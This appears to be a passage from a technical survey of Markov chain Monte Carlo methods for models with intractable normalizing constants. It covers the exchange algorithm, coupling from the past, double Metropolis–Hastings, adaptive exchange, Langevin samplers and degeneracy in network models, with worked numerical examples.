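The last bracket resembles the slope of the log-likelihood, s(y) − E_θ[s(Y)], but uses one simulated data set, w, in place of the average. If θ is a triangle parameter and the simulated network has more triangles than the real one, increasing θ lowers the ratio. Only the statistics of w matter, so the program can store those and drop the rest, as Friel (2018) points out in *Evidence and Bayes factor estimation for Gibbs random fields*.

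### Why the chain has the right distribution

It is enough to prove detailed balance: if θ starts out distributed according to the posterior, the chain must move from θ to θ′ as often as from θ′ to θ. Murray and colleagues sketch a proof that fixes one auxiliary data set w at a time. The probability of being at θ, proposing θ′, drawing w and accepting is

[p(θ) f(y; θ) / (Z(θ) p(y))] × q(θ′ | θ) × [f(w; θ′)/Z(θ′)] × min(1, a).

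Multiplying the minimum through turns this into

1/[p(y) Z(θ) Z(θ′)] × min{ p(θ) f(y; θ) q(θ′ | θ) f(w; θ′), p(θ′) f(y; θ′) q(θ | θ′) f(w; θ) }.

Swapping θ and θ′ exchanges the two entries in the braces and leaves the product Z(θ)Z(θ′) unchanged, so the expression stays the same. The move from θ′ to θ through the same w therefore has the same probability. Summing over all w proves detailed balance.

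The proof uses the factor f(w; θ′)/Z(θ′), which comes from drawing w exactly. If w comes from some other distribution, that factor changes and the symmetry generally fails. *A categorical account of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm* (Cornish and Wang, 2026) presents the same argument as a single swap. It treats θ, w and θ′ as one state and exchanges θ with θ′ while w stays fixed.

### How a single noisy estimate can give an exact sampler

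The last factor in step 3 is an estimate of the missing ratio. Its average over draws from the model at θ′ is

Σ [f(w; θ′)/Z(θ′)] × [f(w; θ)/f(w; θ′)] = Σ f(w; θ)/Z(θ′) = Z(θ)/Z(θ′).

The estimate is unbiased, but it can be very noisy. In the ring, Z(0)/Z(0.5) = 0.592, but a ring drawn at θ′ = 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.135 with probability 0.546, 1 with probability 0.444, and 7.39 with probability 0.010.

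The errors cancel between a move and its reverse. Dividing the estimate by the true ratio gives

[f(w; θ)/f(w; θ′)] / [Z(θ)/Z(θ′)] = p(w | θ)/p(w | θ′).

A ring with alternating signs produces the estimate 7.39, which is 12.5 times too high and makes the move to 0.5 too easy. But such rings are 12.5 times as common at θ = 0 as at θ = 0.5, and the chain draws its auxiliary ring at θ = 0 when it proposes the return move. For that move, the same ring gives the reciprocal estimate, which makes the return too hard by the same factor.

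The ring with all four sites matching, where s(y) = 4, illustrates the algorithm. The prior gives θ = 0 and θ = 0.5 equal probability, and the chain always proposes switching from one to the other.

| Auxiliary ring | s(w) | Probability, 0 to 0.5 | a, 0 to 0.5 | Probability, 0.5 to 0 | a, 0.5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sites match | 4 | 0.546 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Two pairs match, two differ | 0 | 0.444 | 7.39 | 0.750 | 0.135 |
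| Signs alternate | −4 | 0.010 | 54.6 | 0.125 | 0.018 |

The chain always accepts the move from 0 to 0.5, since a is never below 1. It accepts the reverse move with probability 0.125 × 1 + 0.750 × 0.135 + 0.125 × 0.018 = 0.229. The long-run odds of 0.5 against 0 are therefore 1/0.229 = 4.37, which matches the exact posterior odds even though the program never computed Z.

In this case the acceptance probabilities equal those of Metropolis–Hastings with a known Z. Usually the noise makes the chain move less often. If the observed ring is mixed, Metropolis–Hastings with a known Z accepts the move to 0.5 with probability 0.592 and always accepts the return, while the exchange algorithm accepts them with probabilities 0.528 and 0.892. The ratio of the two probabilities is the same for both methods, so both sample from the same posterior.

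Averaging several auxiliary draws reduces the noise but invalidates the exchange algorithm's proof of correctness. The reciprocal of an average generally differs from the average of the reciprocals, so a move and its reverse no longer match. Lu and Friel (2026), in *Bayesian Strategies for Repulsive Spatial Point Processes*, note that this "noisy" version is guaranteed to have the right long-run distribution only with one draw or in the limit of infinitely many. With two draws in the mixed ring, the algorithm gives 0.5 a posterior probability of 0.370 instead of 0.372. The error is small here, but it shows that unbiasedness alone is not enough. *On the utility of Metropolis-Hastings with asymmetric acceptance ratio* (2018) describes using different acceptance ratios for a move and its reverse, which can speed up convergence considerably on parallel hardware.

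### Bridging and the first tests

Murray and colleagues also introduced bridging, which reduces the noise while keeping the sampler exact. After drawing w from the model at θ′, the program applies m further Markov chain steps that move it gradually toward the model at θ. For lattice and network models, each step targets a parameter value between the two. With m = 1, the single step targets the midpoint. The average of s over the m + 1 data sets along this path then replaces s(w) in the ratio. The reverse move can follow the same path backward, which gives the reciprocal estimate, so detailed balance still holds. Bridging needs only one exact draw per proposal, and the extra steps take little computation by comparison.

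They tested these methods first on a problem with a known answer. The data are one observation, y = 1, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown precision θ (one over the variance). The normalizing constant is easy to compute, but the samplers treated it as unknown.

One experiment drew proposals directly from the posterior. A sampler that could compute Z would accept all of them, so every rejection comes from the noise. For such proposals, the exchange algorithm's acceptance probability is the overlap between the data distributions at θ and θ′, which is the sum or integral of the smaller of p(w | θ) and p(w | θ′). This overlap is 0.68 between precisions of 1 and 4. Without bridging, the exchange algorithm did considerably worse than the auxiliary variable method with a well-chosen θ̂. One bridging step was enough to match the bridged version of that method. Bringing acceptance close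 to 1 took many steps, with diminishing returns.

The other experiment used small random steps from the current value, which is how most people run MCMC. Here the exchange algorithm clearly performed better than the auxiliary variable method, and with a few bridging steps it reached the acceptance rate of a sampler that uses the exact Z. As θ′ approaches θ, the exchange algorithm's estimate of Z(θ)/Z(θ′) approaches 1 whatever w is. The auxiliary variable method's estimate need not, because θ̂ may be far from both θ and θ′.

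The second test used a 10 by 30 Ising lattice with its edges joined into a torus. Murray and colleagues simulated the data at an interaction of 0.3 with no overall preference for either value, and inferred both parameters with proposals of width 0.01. They measured efficiency as the effective number of independent posterior draws per unit of simulation. The exchange algorithm was more efficient than the auxiliary variable method, with or without bridging. Bridging improved efficiency only with a single step, because the extra simulation for more steps outweighed the benefit. These conditions favour the exchange algorithm, because the proposals are small and exact draws are practical on a lattice of this size and interaction strength.

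### K observations need K auxiliary draws

With K independent observations, the sampler needs an estimate of [Z(θ)/Z(θ′)]^K. To get one, it draws w₁, …, w_K independently from the model at θ′ and multiplies the K ratios f(w_i; θ)/f(w_i; θ′), as Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra (2025) describe in *Exact and Approximate MCMC for Doubly-intractable Probabilistic Graphical Models*. The auxiliary data set must have the same form as the real one. The sampler therefore simulates one network when a single network was observed, and makes one joint draw of K trajectories when the data are K corrections with a joint normalizer.

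Drawing one w and raising its ratio to the power K saves work, and a published robotics algorithm does reuse a single draw, but the result is wrong even in a very small model. The following counterexample is an original calculation.

Let each observation w be 0 or 1, with f(w; θ) = e^(θw), and let θ be either 0 or ln 3 with equal prior probability. Then Z(0) = 2 and Z(ln 3) = 4, so a 1 has probability 1/2 under θ = 0 and 3/4 under θ = ln 3. Suppose two of three observations are 1. The likelihood is 1/8 under θ = 0 and 9/64 under θ = ln 3, so the posterior probability of θ = ln 3 is 9/17 ≈ 0.529.

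Now run the sampler with one draw used three times, always proposing the other value.

- **From 0 to ln 3.** The real data contribute a factor of 9. If w = 1 (probability 3/4), the auxiliary factor is (1/3)³ and a = 1/3. If w = 0, a = 9 and the chain accepts. The overall acceptance probability is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/2.
- **From ln 3 to 0.** The real data contribute 1/9. If w = 1 (probability 1/2), a = 27/9 = 3 and the chain accepts. If w = 0, a = 1/9. The overall acceptance probability is 1/2 + 1/18 = 5/9.

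The long-run odds for ln 3 are (1/2)/(5/9) = 0.9, so its probability is 0.474 and the chain favours the wrong hypothesis. With three independent draws, the acceptance probabilities are 46/64 and 46/72, and their ratio is 9/8, the correct value.

Reusing the draw fails because the average of a cube is not the cube of the average. The sampler needs an estimate of (2/4)³ = 0.125, but (f(w; 0)/f(w; ln 3))³ averages 0.278. More data make the error worse. With 23 ones in 30 observations, the exact posterior probability of ln 3 is 0.989, but reusing the draw gives 0.334. As K grows, the sampler's estimate of this probability tends to 1/3 for any fixed mixture of ones and zeros, because the one simulated value, raised to a high power, determines the outcome of every step.

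Doing it properly requires K simulations per proposal. The acceptance rate need not fall, because the posterior's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, and proposals that narrow with it keep the noise in log a about the same size. But Chen and colleagues object that the rule ties the number of simulations to the amount of data, although an analyst might want to choose that number based on how precise the estimate needs to be. They also call exact simulation prohibitive in high dimensions, especially when K is large.

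### Perfect sampling by coupling from the past

An ordinary Markov chain approaches its long-run distribution without ever quite reaching it, so its state after any fixed number of steps is generally not an exact draw. Propp and Wilson (1996), in *Exact sampling with coupled Markov chains and applications to statistical mechanics*, introduced a method that gets exact draws out of such chains, called coupling from the past:

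1. Start a copy of the chain from every possible state at time −T, and drive all the copies with the same random numbers up to time 0.
2. If all of them have merged by time 0, return their common state.
3. If not, start again from time −2T. Keep the old random numbers for the last T steps and generate new ones only for the earlier steps. Go on doubling until the copies merge.

A chain that had been running forever would be exactly in its long-run distribution at time 0. Whatever state it was in at time −T, it would reach the same state at time 0, so that state is an exact draw from the distribution.

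Ulm University's *Propp-Wilson Algorithm; Coupling from the Past* explains that running copies of a chain forward until they first meet doesn't give an exact sample, because the state at that time generally doesn't have the chain's stationary distribution. For example, suppose a chain moves from A to A or B with equal probability, and always moves from B to A. In the long run, it spends two thirds of its time at A. Two copies, one started from each state, can share a coin flip at each step, so that heads sends both to A and tails makes them trade places. They can only meet at A, so the forward method always returns A. Coupling from the past instead returns the state at time 0, which depends on the number of tails since the most recent heads. That state is A if the number is even, which has probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3.

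A lattice with 2^300 states has too many to track individually, but the Ising model with positive θ allows a shortcut. Each step updates the same site in every copy, setting it to +1 if a shared random number falls below the probability of +1 given that site's neighbours in that copy. More +1 neighbours raise this probability, so if one copy starts with +1 everywhere another does, it continues to do so. It is therefore enough to track two copies, one starting from all −1 and one from all +1. Every other copy stays between them, so once these two meet, all have merged. Kendall's *Introduction to CFTP using R* works through an Ising example with code.

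How soon the two copies meet depends on the strength of the interaction. Consider a site with four neighbours, all +1 in the upper copy and all −1 in the lower. At θ = 0.3, one update makes the copies agree at that site with probability 0.17. At θ = 1, the probability is only about 0.0007, and the neighbours' influence soon undoes most of these agreements. On a large lattice, the upper copy therefore stays mostly +1 and the lower mostly −1 for an extremely long time. Samplers that update whole clusters of sites reduce this problem for the plain Ising model. When some pairs of sites favour equal values and others favour opposite ones, as in the magnetic materials called spin glasses, the ordering of the two copies breaks down. *Convergence and coupling for spin glasses and hard spheres* describes an algorithm that tracks small patches of sites instead. It reaches lower temperatures (stronger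 interactions) than earlier exact methods, though reaching the spin-glass transition in three dimensions remained a hope.

*On Russian Roulette Estimates for Bayesian Inference with Doubly-Intractable Likelihoods* (Lyne, Girolami and colleagues, 2015) reports that perfect sampling becomes prohibitively slow for large Ising and Potts models and is not possible for exponential random graph models. "Not possible" is too strong mathematically, since a network on five people has only 1,024 states, and a computer can track each one. If the model uses only edge and triangle counts, with a positive triangle parameter, the two-copy shortcut also applies, starting from the empty and the complete network. But the copies may take far too long to meet, and other common network statistics break the ordering the shortcut relies on.

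Some models with infinitely many states have workable perfect samplers. Lu and Friel study point patterns, such as the positions of trees, in which each pair of points closer than a set distance lowers the pattern's weight. A variant of coupling from the past, included in a standard R package, simulates these patterns exactly. Lu and Friel ran the exchange algorithm for about two and a half hours to produce a reference posterior for judging faster methods.

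Recent work elsewhere tends to give up exact simulation. Haran and colleagues found perfect sampling unviable in all their worked examples. *Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference for Markov Random Fields via Gradient-Informed Grid Selection* (2026) describes perfect sampling as possible but significantly slower for the Potts model, and adopts an approximate exchange algorithm. *Two-Loop Stochastic Mirror Langevin Algorithms for Constrained Sampling* (2026) does the same for high-dimensional graphical models. Researchers usually replace the exact draw with the last state of a finite-length Markov chain, which biases the posterior.

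### What exact simulation would mean for human behaviour

To infer a reward with the exchange algorithm, a program must draw a complete behaviour ξ from the Boltzmann-rational model at each proposed θ′. Recruiting more people would not supply these draws, because people act on their own objectives, not on the proposed θ′.

If a person chooses among 1,000 listed trajectories, exact simulation is simple. The program computes the 1,000 weights, adds them up and picks a trajectory with probability proportional to its weight. Exact simulation is also manageable for small decision problems. On the 10 by 10 grid, the program can use the totals from the backward recursion to draw a path one move at a time. But both methods compute Z(θ′) along the way, so ordinary Metropolis–Hastings would work too, with less noise. The same is true of linear dynamics with quadratic rewards, where trajectories follow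 a normal distribution whose normalizing constant is known.

The exchange algorithm is useful when exact draws are available but Z is not. Rejection sampling can provide exact draws without Z if the reward has a known upper limit R_max. The program draws a behaviour from a simple starting distribution, keeps it with probability exp(β·[R(ξ, θ′) − R_max]), and otherwise tries again. The first behaviour it keeps is an exact draw, but finding one can take too long. For the robot arm with 140 dimensions, if each dimension halved the chance of acceptance, the program would need about 10^42 attempts per draw.

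Exact simulation may be easier for text than for movement. The model of Beigi and colleagues reweights an earlier language model's responses by exp(R/β), so the earlier model, which already produces fluent text, is a natural starting distribution for rejection sampling. If β = 0.1 and the rewards of its responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rejection sampling needs ten attempts per draw on average. If nearly all responses have reward 0, it may need up to about 22,000. Each observed response also needs its own auxiliary response to the same prompt, so 10,000 observations would take about 100,000 attempts per proposed θ′ when rewards are evenly spread. That is a lot of computation, but the draws would be exact.

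No such route is available for most continuous physical tasks. Coupling from the past would need copies of the chain to merge exactly in a continuous space, and an ordering of the states that makes it enough to track a few copies instead of all of them. A reward for avoiding obstacles provides no obvious ordering, because passing on the left and passing on the right may be equally good while the paths between them hit the obstacle. A program that infers rewards for such tasks will usually have to run a Markov chain over trajectories and stop it before it has fully converged.

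## How short simulations bias the posterior

The inner chain, the Markov chain that replaces exact simulation, runs for a fixed number of steps, m, at each proposed θ′. This biases the posterior, and running the outer chain over θ for longer doesn't remove the bias.

### Double Metropolis–Hastings and approximate exchange

Faming Liang introduced the double Metropolis–Hastings algorithm (double MH) in 2010. As Park and Haran (2018), in *Bayesian Inference in the Presence of Intractable Normalizing Functions*, describe it, each iteration has three steps:

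1. Draw a proposal θ′.
2. Start an inner chain at the observed data y and run m Metropolis–Hastings updates whose long-run distribution is the model at θ′.
3. Treat the last state w as if it were an exact draw, and accept or reject θ′ with the exchange algorithm's ratio.

In *Bayesian Parameter Estimation for Latent Markov Random Fields and Social Networks*, Everitt (2012) uses "approximate exchange algorithm" for the same substitution with any starting state. In network analysis the two methods are nearly identical because the inner chain typically starts at the observed network, as Caimo and Gollini note. This is a sensible start because, if θ′ is plausible, the observed data already resemble a draw from the model at θ′.

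The exchange algorithm's proof of detailed balance fails here because the distribution of w after m inner steps depends on the starting state, and w becomes an exact draw only as m goes to infinity.

### When the inner chain barely moves

Suppose the inner chain starts at y and never leaves it, so that w = y. With symmetric proposals, the acceptance ratio becomes

a = [p(θ′)/p(θ)] × exp((θ′ − θ)·[s(y) − s(y)]) = p(θ′)/p(θ).

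The likelihood terms cancel, so the sampler returns the prior. When all four sites in the ring match, it gives θ = 0.5 a probability of 0.5, while the exact posterior gives 0.814.

If the chain stays at some other fixed state w₀, the ratio is that of an ordinary Metropolis–Hastings sampler for

p(θ) f(y; θ) / f(w₀; θ).

The weight of one arbitrary data set, f(w₀; θ), has replaced Z(θ). If w₀ is a ring with alternating signs, the probability of θ = 0.5 is 0.982. If w₀ is a mixed ring, f(w₀; θ) = 1 and the probability is 0.881, the same as when Z is left out. With a flat prior on an unbounded θ, this target can't be normalized.

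The ring is small enough to calculate what happens in between. For the table, each inner update picks a site at random and redraws its value given its neighbours. The outer chain always proposes switching between θ = 0 and θ = 0.5.

| Inner updates | Probability of θ = 0.5, starting at the data | Starting at alternating signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.982 |
| 1 | 0.638 | 0.929 |
| 2 | 0.715 | 0.867 |
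| 4 | 0.787 | 0.827 |
| 8 | 0.812 | 0.815 |
| No limit | 0.814 | 0.814 |

A chain started at the data often gives an answer between the prior and the posterior, as the first column suggests, but it doesn't have to. A counterexample has three outcomes, A, B and C, with s = 0, −1 and 1, and an inner chain that can move only between A and B or between B and C. The observation is A, and θ is either ln 2 or −ln 2, each with prior probability 0.5. By symmetry, each also has exact posterior probability 0.5. The inner chain runs for one update, which proposes B half the time and accepts it by the Metropolis rule. The sampler then always accepts a move to ln 2 but accepts the reverse move with probability 0.625, so it gives ln 2 a probability of 0.615, above both the prior and the exact posterior. The error arises because one update can reach B but not C, which is two steps from the data.

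Small proposals make the source of the bias easier to see. With one parameter and a small step from θ to θ′, log a is approximately the step size times

(slope of the log prior) + s(y) − s(w).

Averaged over w, the sampler behaves as if the log posterior had this slope with E[s(w_m)] in place of s(w), where w_m is the state after m inner updates at θ. The correct slope contains the model average E_θ[s(Y)]. The bias therefore depends on how far the inner chain has moved the statistics from their observed values toward their model averages.

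Suppose a network model has only an edge count, and the inner chain redraws each possible tie with probability u and otherwise leaves it as observed. The average of s(w) is then (1 − u)·s(y) + u·E_θ[s(Y)], so the likelihood part of the slope is u·(s(y) − E_θ[s(Y)]), which is u times the slope of the true log-likelihood. With a flat prior, the posterior peaks in the right place but is too wide by a factor of about 1/√u. If the chain redraws a quarter of the ties, credible intervals are twice as wide as they should be.

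### Error bounds and what slow mixing does to them

Everitt proves a bound on the error as a function of the inner length, there called M, under four assumptions:

- The exact sampler approaches its target at a geometric rate, with distance at most C_K·ρ_K^n after n steps from any starting point (uniform ergodicity).
- The inner chain also converges geometrically, with distance at most C_L·ρ_L^M, and the same rate ρ_L holds for every θ.
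- The proposal density never exceeds some constant D.
- The approximate sampler has a long-run distribution.

The proof then gives

distance from the exact target ≤ C_K (D + 1) C_L ρ_L^M / (1 − ρ_K).

Distance here means total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The theorem covers the auxiliary variable method of Møller and colleagues, and Everitt states that the same argument works for the approximate exchange algorithm. Everitt calls the assumptions relatively strong and not widely applicable.

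The factor ρ_L^M shrinks quickly only if the inner chain mixes well. With ρ_L = 0.99, 500 inner steps reduce it to 0.007. With ρ_L = 0.9999, they reduce it only to 0.95, and reaching 0.007 takes about 50,000 steps. If θ is unbounded, there may be no rate below 1 that holds for every θ. In the ring, a chain that starts with all sites matching takes an average of 1 + e^(4θ) updates to change any site, which is about 8 updates at θ = 0.5, about 3,000 at θ = 2 and nearly 500 million at θ = 5.

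Alquier, Friel and colleagues (2014), in *Noisy Monte Carlo*, prove a more general result. Suppose that the exact chain is uniformly ergodic with constants C and ρ, and that an approximate chain uses an acceptance ratio whose average absolute error is at most δ. After any number of steps, the distributions of the two chains differ by at most

δ × [λ + Cρ^λ/(1 − ρ)], where λ is log(1/C)/log(ρ) rounded up.

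The bound does not depend on the length of the run, but it is larger when the outer chain mixes more slowly. With C = 2 and ρ = 0.99, the bracketed factor is about 169, so guaranteeing a distance below 0.1 requires δ below about 0.0006.

This result applies to the noisy exchange algorithm, which averages the ratio over N auxiliary data sets. If the prior and proposal densities are bounded above and bounded away from zero, which forces θ into a bounded range, the error is at most a constant divided by √N. The constant includes e^(4TS), where T is the largest size of θ and S the largest size of the statistics. For a 16 by 16 Ising lattice with 480 neighbouring pairs and θ no larger than 0.4, e^(4TS) is about 10^333, so the theorem establishes convergence but doesn't help in choosing N. The theorem also assumes that the N data sets are exact draws, so it doesn't cover averaging over many inner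 chains that are all too short.

Their experiment measured a different trade-off, between how quickly a sampler explores the posterior and how accurate its long-run distribution is. On 20 simulated 16 by 16 lattices, they computed the exact posterior by a recursion that took 36.5 minutes per lattice, then gave each sampler 30 seconds. The noisy exchange algorithm and a noisy Langevin method had much smaller errors in the posterior mean than the standard exchange algorithm, because they explored the posterior faster. All the samplers used auxiliary runs of 1,000 iterations, so even the exchange algorithm was approximate in practice. In a short run, an approximate sampler that explores quickly can be more accurate than a slower one with a better long-run distribution.

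### Park and Haran's comparison

Park and Haran ran several algorithms on the same problems. The first problem was a 10 by 10 Ising lattice, simulated at moderate interaction (θ = 0.2) and at strong interaction (θ = 0.43). The prior on θ was uniform from 0 to 1. Double MH used ten sweeps of the lattice as its inner chain. Each algorithm produced 20,000 posterior samples.

| Algorithm | θ = 0.2: mean (95% interval) | Seconds | θ = 0.43: mean (95% interval) | Seconds |
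|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange with perfect sampling | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.33) | 15 | 0.43 (0.33 to 0.54) | 4,889 |
| Double MH | 0.21 (0.08 to 0.34) | 1.8 | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.61) | 1.7 |
| Noisy double MH, 100 auxiliary draws | 0.20 (0.06 to 0.33) | 71 | 0.47 (0.32 to 0.61) | 75 |
| Adaptive exchange | 0.21 (0.07 to 0.35) | 24 | 0.43 (0.32 to 0.53) | 25 |
| Long reference run | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.33) | – | 0.43 (0.33 to 0.54) | – |

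At moderate interaction, double MH was accurate and about eight times as fast as exact exchange. At strong interaction it was almost 3,000 times as fast, but its mean was too high and its interval about 30% too wide. Both errors shift the result toward the uniform prior, which has a mean of 0.5. Averaging over 100 auxiliary data sets left the mean at 0.47, because each came from an inner chain of the same insufficient length.

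The second test used a network of business ties among 16 Florentine families, modeled with four parameters. Double MH with ten sweeps gave a mean of 1.24 for the parameter on two-stars (pairs of ties that share a person), against 1.27 for the reference. With only one or two sweeps, the approximate algorithms were biased. The third test used about 200 points in a plane that attracted or repelled each other depending on distance, and no perfect sampler was available. Double MH took four minutes and gave a mean of 1.20 for the peak attraction, while a method that is exact in the long run took 55 hours and gave 1.19.

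The fourth test used a nine-parameter model of communication among 27 organizations after the eruption of Mount St. Helens. It compared double MH using ten sweeps with a reference that was also double MH, using 20. The two agreed closely, at 1.93 and 1.89 for one rescaled parameter, but this mainly shows that doubling the inner length changed little. Doubling the length may also change little when an inner chain is stuck in one region, so the comparison is of limited use as a diagnostic.

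### Adaptive exchange

The adaptive exchange algorithm, which Liang and colleagues published in 2016, avoids the bias by reusing simulations from the whole run. Before sampling, the analyst picks a set of parameter values, called particles, that cover the plausible range. An auxiliary chain then moves both among data sets and among particles, while the program gradually estimates Z at each particle and stores every simulated data set x_j together with its particle θ_j. For a proposal θ′, the program picks a stored data set with probability proportional to

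Ẑ(θ_j) × f(x_j; θ′) / f(x_j; θ_j),

and uses it as w in the exchange ratio. These weights favour stored data sets that are more typical of θ′ than of the particle that generated them. As the store grows, the distribution of w converges to the model at θ′.

The method therefore has the right long-run distribution without perfect sampling. Even at strong interaction, the auxiliary chain needs only one sweep per iteration, because it continues an existing simulation instead of drawing afresh each time. It can also move to a particle with weak interaction, rearrange the lattice there and return. Park and Haran summarize the conditions for convergence as a compact data space, weights f bounded away from zero and infinity, shrinking step sizes in the estimates of Z, and a mixing condition on the auxiliary chain. They judge that most problems meet these conditions.

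Memory and dimension are the practical limits. For lattice and network models, the program stores only s(x_j). The point-pattern test had no short list of statistics, so the program would have had to store a distance table of about 200 by 200 at every iteration. The nine-parameter network was also infeasible because it would have needed too many particles. In *Error bounds for simultaneous Wasserstein contractive adaptive increasingly rare MCMC*, Hofstadler and Rudolf (2026) study adaptive samplers that update their approximation of Z less and less often, at steps 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. They bound the mean squared error by a constant divided by the number of steps, multiplied by one plus a term for the remaining bias. They also give what is, to their knowledge, the first cost analysis of adaptive MCMC for doubly intractable problems. The bound requires chains built on different approximations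 of Z to contract at a common rate, an assumption they call restrictive.

### A Langevin sampler with a fixed inner length

Zhang and Liang (2024), in *Bayesian Analysis of Exponential Random Graph Models Using Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain*, drop the accept-or-reject step. Their sampler runs a short inner chain from the observed network, collects m simulated networks w₁, …, w_m, and estimates the slope of the log posterior as

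g = s(y) − (1/m) Σ s(w_i) + slope of the log prior.

It then moves θ by (ε/2)·g plus random noise of variance ε, where ε is a small step size (the full method allows a different one for each parameter). They prove that the sampler's distribution converges to the posterior for any fixed m, provided the network also grows and the number of parameters d grows slowly enough. Caimo and Gollini summarize the result as a guarantee for any fixed m, without mentioning that the network must grow.

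The proof measures error in 2-Wasserstein distance, roughly the root-mean-square distance by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For a network of N people, the part of the error due to short inner chains is of order

√d / (m·N^(κ/2)),

where the curvature of the log posterior grows in proportion to N^κ. But a posterior with that curvature has a standard deviation of order N^(−κ/2) in each parameter, or √d·N^(−κ/2) overall. At fixed m, the guaranteed error therefore shrinks only as fast as the posterior itself does. A program that returned the posterior mean every time would also converge in this sense. The guarantee supports point estimates from large networks, but correct credible intervals need a larger m. In the edge-count model, a Langevin sampler that redraws a quarter of the ties at each step gives intervals twice too wide at every network size.

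The curvature assumption is also stronger than it appears. In the edge-count model, it can hold only if θ stays in a bounded range, because the curvature equals the variance of the number of edges, which goes to zero as θ becomes very large and nearly every tie is present. Zhang and Liang argue instead that the assumption holds throughout the parameter space, including under a flat prior.

They tested point estimates on simulated data from a map of 2,293 US counties, with 50 data sets at each of several parameter settings. The parameter α shifts the balance between the two values, and β sets the interaction strength. At most settings, their Langevin sampler and double MH had similarly small errors. At the strongest setting, α = β = 0.5, the average error in α was 0.002 for the Langevin sampler and 0.071 for double MH, with reported standard deviations of 0.021 and 0.025. Both took about half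 a minute per data set. The exact exchange algorithm took between 7 and 48 minutes at the weaker settings, and they report no result for it at the strongest.

### Contrastive divergence and short-run sampling

Machine-learning researchers use nearly the same slope to train energy-based models. Contrastive divergence starts a short chain at each training example y, runs it for m steps under the current parameters, and changes θ in proportion to the average of s(y) − s(w). Zhang and Liang's update differs only in including the prior and added noise. When the energy E is a neural network, the derivative of −E with respect to the parameters replaces s.

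If the chain doesn't move, the update is zero and the parameters never change, just as double MH returns the prior. Short chains can do better than this when there are many independent examples. Suppose the examples come from the model with true parameters θ*. At θ = θ*, the inner chain leaves their distribution unchanged, so s(w) has the same average as s(y) for any m, and the expected update is zero. The same holds for the average slope in double MH if the program starts one inner chain at each of K independent observations. The double MH posterior can then have the right centre but still be too wide.

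This argument fails if no parameter value describes the data exactly. In the earlier case of three outcomes in a row, if every training example is A, the likelihood is highest at θ = 0, where the three outcomes are equally likely. One inner step from A can reach B but not C. Since s(A) − s(B) = 1, every nonzero update raises θ, so contrastive divergence with m = 1 pushes θ up without limit. Because the chains never reach C, no update counteracts its growing weight, and the learned model eventually puts almost all its probability on C, which never appears in the data.

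Short-run sampling starts each chain from noise. Training then stops changing θ when the average of s after m steps matches the data, even though the long-run average can be quite different. Suppose the sites are independent and start at +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the short run redraws each site from the model with probability 1/2. If 70% of the sites in the data are +1, the short run matches the data only when the fitted model has 90% of its sites at +1, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7. If more than 75% of the sites in the data were +1, no finite parameter value would match them. The trained sampler may still be useful for generating data, but reading its energy as an estimate of log probability would be a mistake.

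### Inner chains that start at a demonstration

In reward inference, a natural inner chain starts at the person's demonstration ξ and proposes small changes to it. If the changes are too small or too few, the simulated trajectory has almost the same feature totals as the demonstration, and the posterior over rewards stays close to the prior. Suppose each inner step closes 1% of the gap between the demonstration's feature total and the model's average. After 20 steps the chain has closed 18% of the gap, so with small proposals the demonstration gets about a fifth of its proper weight.

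Obstacles cause an error that more demonstrations don't reduce. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, the sides are otherwise equivalent, and θ is the reward for passing on the left. With β = 1, the probability of going left is 0.5 if θ = 0 and 0.881 if θ = 2. If these two values of θ have equal prior probability, ten independent demonstrations that all go left give θ = 2 an exact posterior probability of 0.997. But small changes to a path can't move it across the obstacle, so an inner chain that starts on the left stays there. The feature for passing on the left is then 1 in both the real and the simulated trajectories, every ratio equals 1, and the sampler gives θ = 2 a probability of 0.5. If all the inner chains instead started on the right and stayed there, a single demonstration of going left would give θ = 2 a probability of 0.88, when the exact value is 0.64.

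The inner sampler can also be a policy, a rule for choosing actions, trained by reinforcement learning on the reward at θ′ and then used to generate a trajectory. This adds its own error whenever the policy's distribution over trajectories differs from exp(β·R(ξ, θ′))/Z(θ′), and drawing more trajectories doesn't remove it. As an extreme case, a policy trained only to maximize reward goes left for every positive θ in the obstacle example, so its samples don't help distinguish one positive value from another. Training that also rewards randomness in the right proportion can give the correct distribution if the environment is deterministic and training succeeds completely. In a random environment, even a perfect policy generally can't produce that distribution, because it controls only the actions.

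The program can correct the policy's errors if it can compute the probability π(ξ) that the policy generates a given trajectory. It treats each trajectory ξ′ from the policy as a proposal in the inner chain and accepts it with probability

min(1, exp(β·[R(ξ′, θ′) − R(ξ, θ′)]) × π(ξ)/π(ξ′)).

The inner chain's long-run distribution is then correct as long as the policy gives some probability to every possible trajectory. But if the policy almost never goes to the right, the corrected chain may take a very long time to produce a path on that side.

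## Degeneracy: parameters that generate only extreme outcomes

A model is degenerate at a parameter value if it puts nearly all its probability on a few extreme outcomes. In network models these are usually the empty network, with no ties, and the complete network, with a tie between every pair of people. Mark Handcock gives this definition in a chapter of the National Research Council's *Dynamic Social Network Modeling and Analysis* (2003). By then several research groups had reported that their simulated networks kept coming out empty or complete.

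The ring of four sites shows the effect on a small scale. The probability that all four sites match, either all +1 or all −1, rises from 0.546 at θ = 0.5 to 0.998 at θ = 2.

Degeneracy is a property of the distribution, so even perfect sampling from a degenerate model returns extreme networks. This differs from poor sampling, which can misrepresent a reasonable distribution. For example, an inner chain may stay on the left of an obstacle although the model gives both sides equal probability. A model can also fit badly without being degenerate. A model with only an edge count spreads its probability over a vast number of networks, hardly any of which have as many triangles as a typical friendship network. *Assessing Degeneracy in Statistical Models of Social Networks* (Handcock, 2003) distinguishes model degeneracy from inferential degeneracy, in which an estimation method breaks down. This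 can happen because the method simulates at a degenerate parameter value, even if other values describe the data well.

### When a finite estimate exists

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ that makes the observed data most probable. The slope of the log-likelihood, s(y) − E_θ[s(Y)], is zero at the estimate, so the model's average statistics equal the observed ones there. Statisticians call these averages the mean-value parameters, μ(θ).

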